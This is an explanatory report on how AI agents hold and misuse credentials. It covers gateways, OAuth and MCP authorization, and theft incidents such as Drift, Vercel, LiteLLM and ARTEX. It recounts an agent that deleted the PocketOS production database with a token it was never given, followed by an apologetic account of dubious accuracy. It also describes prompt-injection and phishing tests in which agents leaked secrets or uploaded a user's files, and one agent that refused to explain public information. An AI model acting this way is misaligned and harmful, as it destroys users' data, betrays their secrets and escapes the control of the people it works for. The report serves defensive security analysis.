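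A gateway can also check details that an OAuth scope may not cover. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program run. Setting it to five may be routine, while setting it to zero shuts the program down, and both calls use the same tool name. The paper's proposed gateway checks the arguments, logs each decision and limits how often an agent can call a tool. Okta adds that administrators can revoke an agent's access in one place. This cuts off everything the agent reaches through the gateway, but a Slack token left in the agent's settings file would still work.

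These benefits depend on calls reaching the gateway. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) explicitly excludes from its guarantees any path that avoids its proxy. Even a gateway's own designer can overestimate how many paths it covers. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gateway inside an operating system, originally claimed to cover all 123 paths from agents to the system. A later count found 59 paths, of which the gateway covered 43, and the author withdrew the claim.

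Teams have practical reasons to avoid gateways. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) notes that a proxy handling every call adds a network hop to each request, is a single point of failure, and has to parse the format of every API behind it. Delay seems the weakest objection for most agents, since Malik and colleagues put the overhead of MCP at 50 to 200 milliseconds per call, while the model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. Streaming is an exception, because some gateways handle long-lived connections badly. Lyzr says competent teams sometimes route around a gateway for this reason and considers that a justified engineering choice.

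Gateway outages are a harder problem, since someone has to decide in advance how to handle them. Microsoft lets its CASB customers choose between blocking users during an outage and letting them through. Blocking users stops their work, while letting them through means their calls go unchecked.

Teams have few options when a gateway does not support a service. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, recommends a filtering proxy for outgoing connections. It also warns that proxies able to interpret MCP remain limited and should be used with caution, especially for sensitive data.

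The US government made approved internet access points a compulsory gateway for federal agencies' traffic. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, acknowledges that demand grew beyond what these access points could handle. Federal News Network's *CISA provides agencies with long-awaited cloud security guidance* reports that a White House memorandum in September 2019 called the requirement "an obstacle to the adoption of cloud-based infrastructure". The memorandum directed CISA to describe alternatives.

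### How often do agents bypass gateways?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often this happens. Lyzr says a "meaningful share" of agent traffic never went through the gateway but gives no number, and Fishner tells readers to count their own.

*APEX-Harm* (2026) comes closest to usage data. In 180 test runs under attack with Google's Gemini 3.8 model, 7,625 of 8,700 direct tool calls (87.6%) ran code instead of using a dedicated tool such as mail or chat. These calls used MCP, so a gateway could have received them, but it would have had to infer from the code what each program would do. The figure is not a bypass rate, because the study did not separately count the operations inside the code, and the examples it describes are searches of workspace files and inspections of spreadsheets, which need no outside service.

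A gateway's log can't show what share of calls bypass it, because it contains only the calls that arrived. A company would have to compare the log with the service's records. If Slack recorded 1,000 posts with an agent's token in a week and the gateway had forwarded 600 of them, the other 400 went around it, a bypass rate of 40%. Lyzr recommends a similar check against the model provider's bill. Either comparison covers only the accounts and credentials the company knows about, so it could miss a forgotten key that is used every day.

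## What have agents done with credentials they were not meant to use?

An agent with a credential and a direct route to a service can do serious damage even without an attacker. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent used an API token that nobody had given it for the task.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

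Most of this account comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

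The agent needed a credential for this, so it searched for one and found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database that customers were using. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted everything else he could do through Railway's API.

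According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too, and the newest backup he could recover was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent that Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

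Some reports of the deletion get details wrong. AI Incident Database's *Report 7311* (2026) reproduces an article that dates it to "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes an outage of more than 30 hours. But Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, and that by then his customers were working again from the old backup.

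Railway recovered the data. Crane announced this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the company used.

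### What would have prevented the loss?

Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The safeguard covered only one route to the data, which is the same weakness as a gateway that agents can bypass. On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for the API. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens.

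The loss had five separate causes, and a different change would have dealt with each:

| Cause | Change | Would it have saved the data by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume without asking | A model that stops and asks | Yes, if it always did so |
| The token permitted far more than domain changes | A token for domains only | Yes, unless the agent found another credential |
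| The token was in a file the agent could read | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach | Yes, unless the agent found another credential |
| The API deleted at once, without confirmation | A delay, or approval by a person | Yes, if someone noticed in time or read the request properly |
| The backups went with the volume | Backups stored elsewhere | Mostly; PocketOS would have lost changes since the last backup |

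The 48-hour delay would have been the most reliable way to prevent the loss, provided it also covered the backups. It works regardless of which token an agent finds or why the agent acts. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so PocketOS would have had plenty of time to stop the deletion. A confirmation step would have been weaker unless it involved a person, because an agent can type "DELETE" into a box as easily as it can send the original request. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete.

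Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that customers can't limit a Railway token at all, and that nothing warned him this one could delete volumes. The first claim is wrong, since Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover only one workspace or one project. The second is harder to judge. In August 2025, Railway's *Public API Reference* stated that an account token has access to all the account's resources. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced one with too much access.

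Crane still has a point, because Railway doesn't let users limit a token to particular actions. According to Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, a project token works in a single environment, such as staging or production. The page lists no token that permits only domain changes. A project token for managing Crane's production domains would presumably still have let the agent delete the production volume.

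The delay on deletions leaves other risks in place. An account token still permits any action its owner may take, and the API's commands include resetting database passwords, which the delay does not undo. Railway now publishes instructions telling AI agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job. That may help an agent setting up its own access, but the PocketOS agent found a token that somebody else had already made.

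### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Many headlines called this reply a confession. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* describes it as an almost minute-by-minute log, but the text Crane quotes contains no times.

The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation based on the conversation, which may not match what caused the action. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, so an owner who has just lost his database may well get the apology he seems to expect.

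The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule, but the rule it quoted didn't quite apply. That rule forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a git command. A sensible reader would see that the rule was meant to prevent this kind of damage, but Crane's claim that the agent broke an explicit safety rule is stronger than the quoted text supports.

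What the agent did is better established than why it did it. Railway confirms the request, the token's broad permissions and the immediate deletion. The account of what led up to the request comes mainly from Crane, an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers. Railway also had its own reputation to protect. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

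### Agents that gave credentials away in tests

Disclosing a credential can be as harmful as using one. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe tests in which Okta's threat intelligence team ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can control a computer, on several language models and tried to get it to reveal stored secrets.

In one test, the agent only had to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. It was running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual content restrictions. The testers had told it that it had a tool for managing credentials, and had told it not to reveal any. When the form asked for an email address, the agent entered its entire store of credentials, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub token.

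Agents running on Anthropic's models also disclosed secrets, though in more contrived circumstances. One running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an attacker a Wi-Fi password. Another, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave up an OAuth token, but the test assumed that the attacker had already taken over the messaging account the owner used to control the agent, so the attacker's messages appeared to come from the owner. In another test, an agent handed over a refresh token and then immediately warned that the user should revoke it.

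The agents also refused some requests. Agents running on Claude models often recognised a suspicious request and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. One became so wary that it wouldn't explain how the computer stored a session token, although that information was public. Kirk and Daly give no success rates, so their tests show that such disclosures can happen but not how often. The article recommends managing agents' access, and Okta sells products for doing so.

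In one of Anthropic's own exercises in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like ordinary task instructions but also told the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so this rate applies to that one attack, not to attacks in general.

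Anthropic argues that the model had little chance of catching this, because the instruction came from the user and a human contractor would have followed it too. This seems slightly too pessimistic. Few legitimate tasks involve sending a cloud credential to a stranger's server, and a model could learn to refuse that whoever asks. But Anthropic is right that blocking the outgoing request, or keeping the credentials where the agent can't read them, would have worked without the model noticing anything. (When staff shared the prompt in Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the team added a marker to the thread to detect any agent that picked it up.)

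An agent can also use a credential that an attacker has supplied. Anthropic describes a flaw that outsiders reported in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own Anthropic API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The product's network filter allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic, an approved destination. Restricting the user's credentials wouldn't have helped, since the agent didn't use them. Anthropic fixed the flaw by rejecting requests to its API that don't carry the session's own token.

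### A missing configuration file, and the July disclosures

A coding assistant exposed production passwords during a routine code review while looking for its missing configuration file. It was not under attack or being tested for honesty. Udinmwen, who reported the case in November 2026, writes that the assistant also exposed tokens for a human resources system and repeatedly read whole configuration files across ten sessions. Just reading a secret can expose it, because an agent normally sends what it reads to the company that runs the model.

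The vendor behind the account appears to be NordLayer, since the article is tagged with its product AI Scout. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) explains that AI Scout lets companies monitor their employees' AI tools, prompts and agents. NordLayer therefore benefits from publicity about agents that misbehave unobserved. The behaviour is plausible, since a helpful assistant might search more widely for a missing file, but one case isn't enough to tell how common it is.

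In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* describes a case in which a model's code took credentials and gained access to further systems.

### Better judgement or less powerful credentials?

One response to these cases is that models need better judgement about authority. The PocketOS agent seems to have assumed that it was allowed to use a token because it could. A careful employee who found a colleague's key would normally ask before using it, and would realise that nobody had provided the key for this job even without knowing what was in the volume. Okta's tests suggest that models already differ in this judgement, so training can presumably improve it.

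But better judgement would still leave some failures. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model reviews commands so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic reports that the reviewer misses about 17% of overeager actions, meaning harmful steps that nobody requested. If misses were independent, an agent that attempted ten such actions would get at least one past the reviewer about 84% of the time. Anthropic also notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal.

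Human approval is also a weak safeguard. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users approved anything dangerous.

The other response is that no credential within an agent's reach should permit this much harm. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, points out that standard definitions of an insider threat depend on what someone can access, not what they intend. By that standard, it makes little difference whether the PocketOS agent was careless, confused or trying to help. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, stands to gain from this view, as does Okta. Anthropic has more reason than either to praise its models' judgement, yet it also recommends limiting what an agent can reach before trying to shape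 how it behaves.

The case for limiting credentials is stronger, because a limit works the same way whether the model misreads its task or an attacker or user misleads it. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted anything with a domain-only token, however badly it reasoned. Where a service offers such limits, companies can also set them without waiting for better models.

No company can apply the principle to every credential, though. An agent whose job is to remove old databases needs a credential that can delete databases, and it could delete the wrong one. Delaying deletions makes that mistake reversible, but a company can't recall a payment or a published password. If an agent's work includes actions that can't be undone, its owner still has to rely on the model's judgement or on a person who reads each request before approving it.

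## What happens when an agent's standing credentials are stolen?

A thief who copies an agent's credential can use it without the agent, whereas at PocketOS the agent itself misused a token. Between August 2025 and November 2026, thieves took such credentials from a vendor's token store, an AI tool that one employee had connected, machines that had installed a malicious package, and public code.

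### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. According to The Record, it is typically connected to their data in Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Each connection depended on OAuth tokens that Drift stored in its own cloud environment.

Salesloft, the company that owns Drift, said an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the tokens (CyberScoop, *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*). When the article was published, Salesloft had not explained how either break-in happened.

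*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, so the tokens had worked for at least twelve days after the thief began using them. Google, the researchers' employer, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

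One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that the thief first logged in to its Salesforce account late on 12 August (Cloudflare, 2025). Over the next two days the thief counted records, studied how the support team handled cases and looked up the limits on API use. The main theft came on 17 August, when the thief exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August, six days after the export and three days after Salesloft cut off the access.

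The thief didn't need an employee's password or second factor, because the tokens came from a connection that Cloudflare had approved long before. The requests went from rented servers to Salesforce, so a gateway on Cloudflare's network would not have received them. Microsoft, which investigated this and similar campaigns, found that they produced none of the usual signs of a suspicious login and often looked like the normal work of the connected application.

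Restricting the network addresses from which Salesforce accepts a vendor's token might have helped, and Cloudflare now recommends it. The final export came from a server at DigitalOcean, a cloud hosting company, and such a rule could have blocked it. The rule might still have failed, because the intruder had been inside Drift's own AWS environment and might have been able to send requests from there.

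Revoking the tokens did not end the risk, because the exported data contained other credentials. Customers who ask for technical help sometimes paste keys into the support ticket. Larsen and colleagues think the thief mainly wanted these, because they saw searches of the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data, replaced them all and saw no suspicious use. But according to its timeline, it replaced them between 26 and 29 August, so some probably still worked nine days or more after the thief copied them.

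Salesloft first told customers that only those with a Salesforce connection were at risk, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also used tokens from Drift's email product to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft could replace the keys for OAuth connections centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key at the service that issued it.

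Attackers have since repeated the method. In November 2025 they used applications published by Gainsight, another software company, to extract data from the Salesforce accounts of several of its customers. In June 2026 they did the same after breaking into Klue, a market intelligence company.

### Context.ai and Vercel

The Drift thief used a vendor's tokens to reach data indirectly. The attackers in the Vercel breach followed a longer chain of access, which began with one employee's use of an AI tool.

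Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. In a bulletin on 19 April, Vercel (2026) explained that one of its employees used Context.ai, a small outside product with an OAuth connection to Google Workspace. Attackers who had compromised Context.ai used its access to take over the employee's Workspace account. That gave them the employee's Vercel account, which they used to get into Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables.

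A Workspace token should permit only the actions in its scope, but Vercel doesn't explain how the attackers used Context.ai's access to take control of the whole account. This matters because a narrower scope might have stopped the attack at the first step if the employee had approved very broad access, but might not have if the attackers used some other weakness.

Trend Micro, a security company, traces the breach to an infection with password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026, roughly two months before the breach was disclosed. An early version of its analysis, since corrected, dated the intrusion to around June 2024, almost two years before disclosure. Vercel does not say when the employee granted access or when it was revoked, so two months is a rough upper limit on how long the attackers could have used the stolen access before disclosure.

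Vercel's customers could already mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attackers decrypted only variables without this mark, but those could contain API keys, database passwords and signing keys. Since the breach, Vercel has been working on stronger defaults.

Presumably few of these customers knew that a Vercel employee used Context.ai, let alone checked its security. A gateway between a customer's agents and the services they use would not have helped, because the attackers took the keys from Vercel's systems and could use them from anywhere.

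Vercel told affected customers to replace their keys immediately. It also warned that the stolen keys would still work at the services that had issued them, even if customers deleted their projects or their whole Vercel accounts. It published the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth application so that administrators at other companies could look for it, since the same compromise may have affected hundreds of the tool's users. A wider search then found a few more compromised accounts. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

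### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a model gateway that lets a program use hundreds of language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers used a standing credential they had stolen from LiteLLM to publish two malicious versions of the gateway on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explains how it happened. Before each release, an automated system checked the code with a security scanner called Trivy. The system didn't specify a version of Trivy and picked up a compromised one. The scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the release process, where the credentials for publishing new versions were stored as fixed secrets, so the malicious code could read them.

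According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers then appear to have uploaded their versions to PyPI without going through the official release process. This works the same way as a gateway bypass. LiteLLM had a process meant to check each release, but the credential alone was enough for PyPI to accept the upload.

The malicious versions searched each machine for environment variables, cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web domain that looked like LiteLLM's own. People who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected, because the image installed specific, older versions. Developers who installed the package without specifying a version were at greater risk. Some of them may not have known they were using LiteLLM, since an agent framework or MCP server could install it automatically.

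Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for the English health service, gives 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, or about three hours. Integrity360, a security company, says outside researchers discovered the malware at 11:48, when a bug in it crashed their system. That is about half an hour after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended, though the researchers could have installed the package earlier. It is safer to assume the longer period, since LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day to check.

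The reported size of the theft is less well supported. Some reports put it at 300 GB of data and 500,000 stolen identities, but neither LiteLLM's advisory nor the founders' account gives any total for the data or the victims. LiteLLM would have had difficulty counting either, because the stolen data went straight from other people's machines to the attackers. The figures are best treated as unverified until someone with access to that data confirms them.

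PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted the packages by 16:00, but the keys the attackers had collected kept working until their owners replaced them. LiteLLM told users to assume that every credential on an affected machine had been stolen. Replacing them all takes a long time if the owner doesn't know which keys are on the machine, and missing one leaves the attackers with access. LiteLLM replaced its own keys and began moving its releases to short-lived credentials.

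A similar attack in November 2026 used Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious releases stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for automated jobs on GitHub. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if the developer didn't run an agent.

### ARTEX and the time defenders have

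ARTEX is a program that uses language models to carry out penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Its developer said it was for authorised testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026, and criminals were using it by August. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

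On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application uses its secret to prove its identity to the authorization server. Anyone who has the secret can sign in as the application and do whatever the organisation allows the application to do. This sign-in involves no user, so it requires no user password or second factor.

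Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that Microsoft saw the attackers use still-valid secrets to enter organisations' accounts, starting on 28 October. In one case, they took data from the organisation's cloud storage and from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing keys and passwords. They also ran up usage of the victim's AI services.

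One intrusion was strikingly fast. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an agent that began taking data from a key vault five minutes after it had started searching GitHub. Its first requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the API. About 28 seconds later, it had corrected the mistake without human help. (GitGuardian sponsored the article and one of its employees wrote it, but the timings come from Microsoft's investigation.)

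The Drift thief's final export from Cloudflare was just as fast, but the preparation took longer. More than four days passed between the first login and the export, and the thief spent several hours of that time learning how the account was organised. An agent can do much of that work in seconds. The comparison is loose, because the Drift thief had hundreds of other victims to deal with and wanted a different kind of data, but it suggests that defenders will mainly lose the days in which they might have noticed someone exploring the account.

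The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It also notes that ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic that may set off alerts. Even then, the response may come too late, because someone has to read the alert, work out which credential is involved and find a person with the authority to revoke it. In a five-minute intrusion, the controls that matter are those already in place, such as narrow permissions or restrictions on where the credential works.

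The five-minute figure comes from one case, and people presumably quote it because it is extreme. It measures time from the start of the search, not from the leak. A secret might have been public for years before any agent looked for it, as many are, and a patient human could have found it too. Revoking old secrets would help against both agents and humans. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the program, including Salt Typhoon, and describes them as speeding up work they already did.

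Agents make it easier for more people to find secrets. GitGuardian counted about 45 attack frameworks that use agents, and only four include a dedicated tool for finding secrets. The others rely on general abilities such as running commands and reading web pages. ARTEX wasn't the first case. In September, *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) described agent-driven attacks on Azure that used compromised application identities. The attackers deleted resources as well as looking for credentials.

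To end this kind of access, the organisation has to replace the application secret and check what else has changed. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX sometimes added their own credentials to an existing OAuth application. If the organisation replaces only the leaked secret, the attackers can still sign in with the credentials they added.

### Why a new password may not end the access

People who suspect a break-in often change their password first. That helps if the thief has the password, but none of the four thefts depended on the thief continuing to use one.

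An OAuth application renews its access with a refresh token, not the user's password, so changing the password doesn't automatically cut it off. Some providers sometimes revoke tokens when a password changes, but Microsoft doesn't for applications that have their own credentials.

This is partly a side effect of a useful OAuth feature. The user can revoke one application's access without affecting the others, but someone has to find the right application first.

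A second factor has the same limitation, because users provide it when they sign in, and renewing a token doesn't require them to sign in. It can stop a thief from using a stolen password to make a new grant, but it may not help if the thief tricks the user into making one. In campaigns that Microsoft observed from mid-2025, attackers phoned employees, pretended to be from IT support and talked them through approving a malicious application. Because the employees signed in to their own accounts, the sign-in could pass every check.

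| Stolen credential | Would a new user password end the access? | What would end it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's OAuth tokens | Not necessarily | Revoking Drift's grant | Keys in the exported support cases |
| Context.ai's OAuth access | Not necessarily | Revoking the grant and securing the accounts the attackers took over | Keys from customers' environment variables |
| Keys taken by the malicious LiteLLM versions | No | Replacing each key at the service that issued it | Any key the owner overlooked |
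| Application secrets found with ARTEX | No | Replacing the secret | Credentials the attackers added |

The last column shows why a company can revoke the right credential and still have an intruder. In three of the rows, the attackers used the first credential to obtain or create others, each with its own lifetime.

### One vendor, many customers

One token store contained working credentials for 700 companies, so the Drift thief didn't have to break into each one. The FBI describes a larger case involving ARTEX, in which a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service gave attackers access to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations.

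The risk grows quickly as a company connects more tools. Suppose it has given tokens to 20 vendors, and each has a 2% chance of losing them in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The 2% is only an illustration, and real vendors differ widely, but the company's security depends on vendors it may know little about, as Vercel's did on Context.ai, a small company with one user who mattered to Vercel.

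One advantage of central storage is that someone can shut off all access in one place. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the thief's access to every customer's Salesforce data on a single day, including customers who didn't yet know they had a problem. Nobody could do this after the LiteLLM attack, because the stolen keys belonged to many owners and worked at many services. Each owner had to act separately. A company that collects its agents' keys in its own credential broker faces a similar trade-off.

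The Drift shutdown was still late, and customers had little chance to act sooner. The vendor had the tokens, and Salesforce had the best record of how the thief was using them. A customer could have looked for unusual exports in its own Salesforce logs, but it would have had to monitor a trusted integration that normally read the same data.

### Did the agents make a difference?

The thief never had to deceive Drift, an AI chat agent, or even talk to it, though news reports often describe the theft as an AI incident. The theft could have happened the same way if Drift had been an ordinary contact form with the same access to Salesforce. The attacks through Gainsight and Klue followed the same pattern without a chat agent.

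Vercel's account of the Context.ai attack also says that the attackers used the tool's access to a Google account, and nothing in it suggests that a language model made a bad decision. The malware in LiteLLM searched for files and variables that exist on any developer's machine. In all three cases, the theft involved an AI product but didn't depend on its use of AI.

AI products probably contributed indirectly. An assistant is much more useful when it can read its user's email and documents, so employees have a reason to give it more access than they would give a simpler tool. Many AI vendors are also young companies that hold tokens for much larger companies. A machine that runs agents tends to have keys for several language models and services, which makes it a good target for malware like the kind in LiteLLM.

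In the ARTEX attacks, the attackers' agent found the secret, tried it, read the error messages and corrected its requests, work that used to take a person's time. The victims didn't need agents of their own, because an old application secret for a payroll script, left in a public repository by someone who has since changed jobs, would have worked just as well.

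## How does OAuth work between agents and tools, and how well is it implemented?

MCP settings files hold so many keys partly because many servers accept nothing else. For remote servers, MCP also has a sign-in based on OAuth. The user approves access in a browser, and the AI application gets a token that works at one MCP server, so nobody has to paste a key. But Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that offer this sign-in and found at least one security flaw in each.

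OAuth is harder for MCP than for the photo-printing service in Hardt's example. The printing service's developers chose the photo site and could register with it in advance. The Model Context Protocol blog points out that an MCP user can paste in the address of a server that the application's developers have never heard of. The application then has to find out where to sign in and identify itself to an authorization server that has no record of it.

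### From the first request to the code

Suppose a developer adds a chat service's MCP server to her coding application. Under the 28 July version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the application first calls the server without a token. The server returns error 401, the standard web response to a request without valid credentials, along with the address of a document that explains how to sign in. The response can also name the scope that the request needs, so that the application doesn't ask for more. If it names none, the application should request every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only the basic ones.

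The document names one or more authorization servers, and the application fetches the sign-in details from one of them. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the application to check that these details belong to the server it asked. If details fetched from attacker.example name honest.example as the issuer, the application must reject them. This stops an attacker's server from passing itself off as an honest one.

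Discovery also creates a risk because the application fetches addresses that the MCP server supplies. A malicious server could supply the address of a machine inside a company's network, so the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends blocking requests to private addresses.

The next step is registration, which gives the authorization server the application's name, to show to the user, and its redirect address, where the browser will deliver the result. Registration should stop attackers from using a familiar application's name and receiving the result themselves. It is the hardest step to get right, and its rules have changed the most.

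The application then opens the developer's browser at the authorization server. She signs in, sees which application is requesting access and to what, and approves. The browser returns to the redirect address with a temporary code.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) covers several attacks on this exchange. Attackers might substitute their own redirect address, so the authorization server must accept only addresses that exactly match a registered one. They might insert the result of a different sign-in into the user's, so the application should send a random value, called the state, and discard any reply that doesn't return it. They might also run a malicious authorization server and try to trick the application into sending it a code from a legitimate one. To prevent this "mix-up", the application compares the issuer named in the reply with the server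 it chose.

### PKCE with small numbers

The application still has to exchange the code for a token. A program on a user's computer can't reliably keep a secret, because anyone with a copy can take the program apart to find it. Without some other proof of which application requested the code, a thief who intercepted the code could exchange it first.

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes the application prove that it started the sign-in. Suppose the rule is to square a number and keep the last three digits. The application secretly picks 482, whose square is 232,324, and sends 324 with the sign-in request. When it later exchanges the authorization code for a token, it also sends 482. The authorization server applies the same rule, gets 324 and issues the token. A thief who has the code and has seen 324 still needs a number whose square ends in 324.

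With such small numbers, the thief would soon find one (18 works too). Real PKCE uses a long random string and the SHA-256 hash function, which makes guessing impractical. OAuth also has a "plain" method, in which the application sends the secret itself at the start, as if it had sent 482 instead of 324. Anyone who saw that first request would have the secret needed to use the code. MCP applications must use the hashed version if they technically can, and must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

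PKCE protects the authorization code but not the access token issued in exchange for it. It proves that the same program started and finished the sign-in, not that the program is trustworthy. It doesn't stop attackers who start a sign-in themselves, because they know the secret.

### A token for one server

When an application requests a token, it must always name the MCP server where it will use the token. The authorization server can record this name in the token as its audience, and an MCP server must reject any token issued for a different server. Without this check, a malicious MCP server could try the tokens it receives on other servers. Some authorization servers don't support this feature.

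A token's audience limits where the token works, but anyone who steals a bearer token can still use it at the intended server. Setting an audience also doesn't force agents to go through an MCP gateway. If the gateway only forwards the token, an agent that can read the token can send it straight to the MCP server. But a token for the chat service's MCP server should fail at the chat service's ordinary API, provided the two check for different audiences. That rules out one of the simplest ways to bypass the MCP server's own controls.

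### How the rules changed

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one machine and gained sign-in later. In the table, "recommended" means developers should comply unless they have a reason not to.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for sign-ins over the web; dynamic registration recommended |
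| June 2025 | Servers must publish where to sign in and reject tokens meant for others |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents recommended; dynamic registration becomes optional |
| July 2026 | Applications must check the issuer if the reply names one; dynamic registration deprecated |

In dynamic registration, the application sends its name and redirect address to the authorization server and gets an identifier back. This needs no human involvement, but the maintainers found several problems with it. Each installation can create a new record, so an administrator may find hundreds or thousands of entries for one application. Anyone on the internet can add records. Registration alone also doesn't verify the name, so a malicious program can register as "Claude Desktop".

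With a client metadata document, the application's identifier is a web address, such as app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json. Its developers publish the application's name and redirect addresses there, and the authorization server fetches the file during sign-in. Attackers can publish a file only on a domain they control, and they can't add their own redirect address to somebody else's file. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) tells applications to use an existing registration if they have one, otherwise a metadata document, and dynamic registration only as a fallback.

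Metadata documents work less well for desktop programs, whose redirect address usually points back to the user's own computer. A malicious program running there can present an honest program's document and collect the authorization code at the same address. The maintainers suggest that the honest program's company could vouch for it with a short-lived signed statement, or that the operating system could eventually vouch for it. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), which defines the metadata format, was still a draft in its 6 July version.

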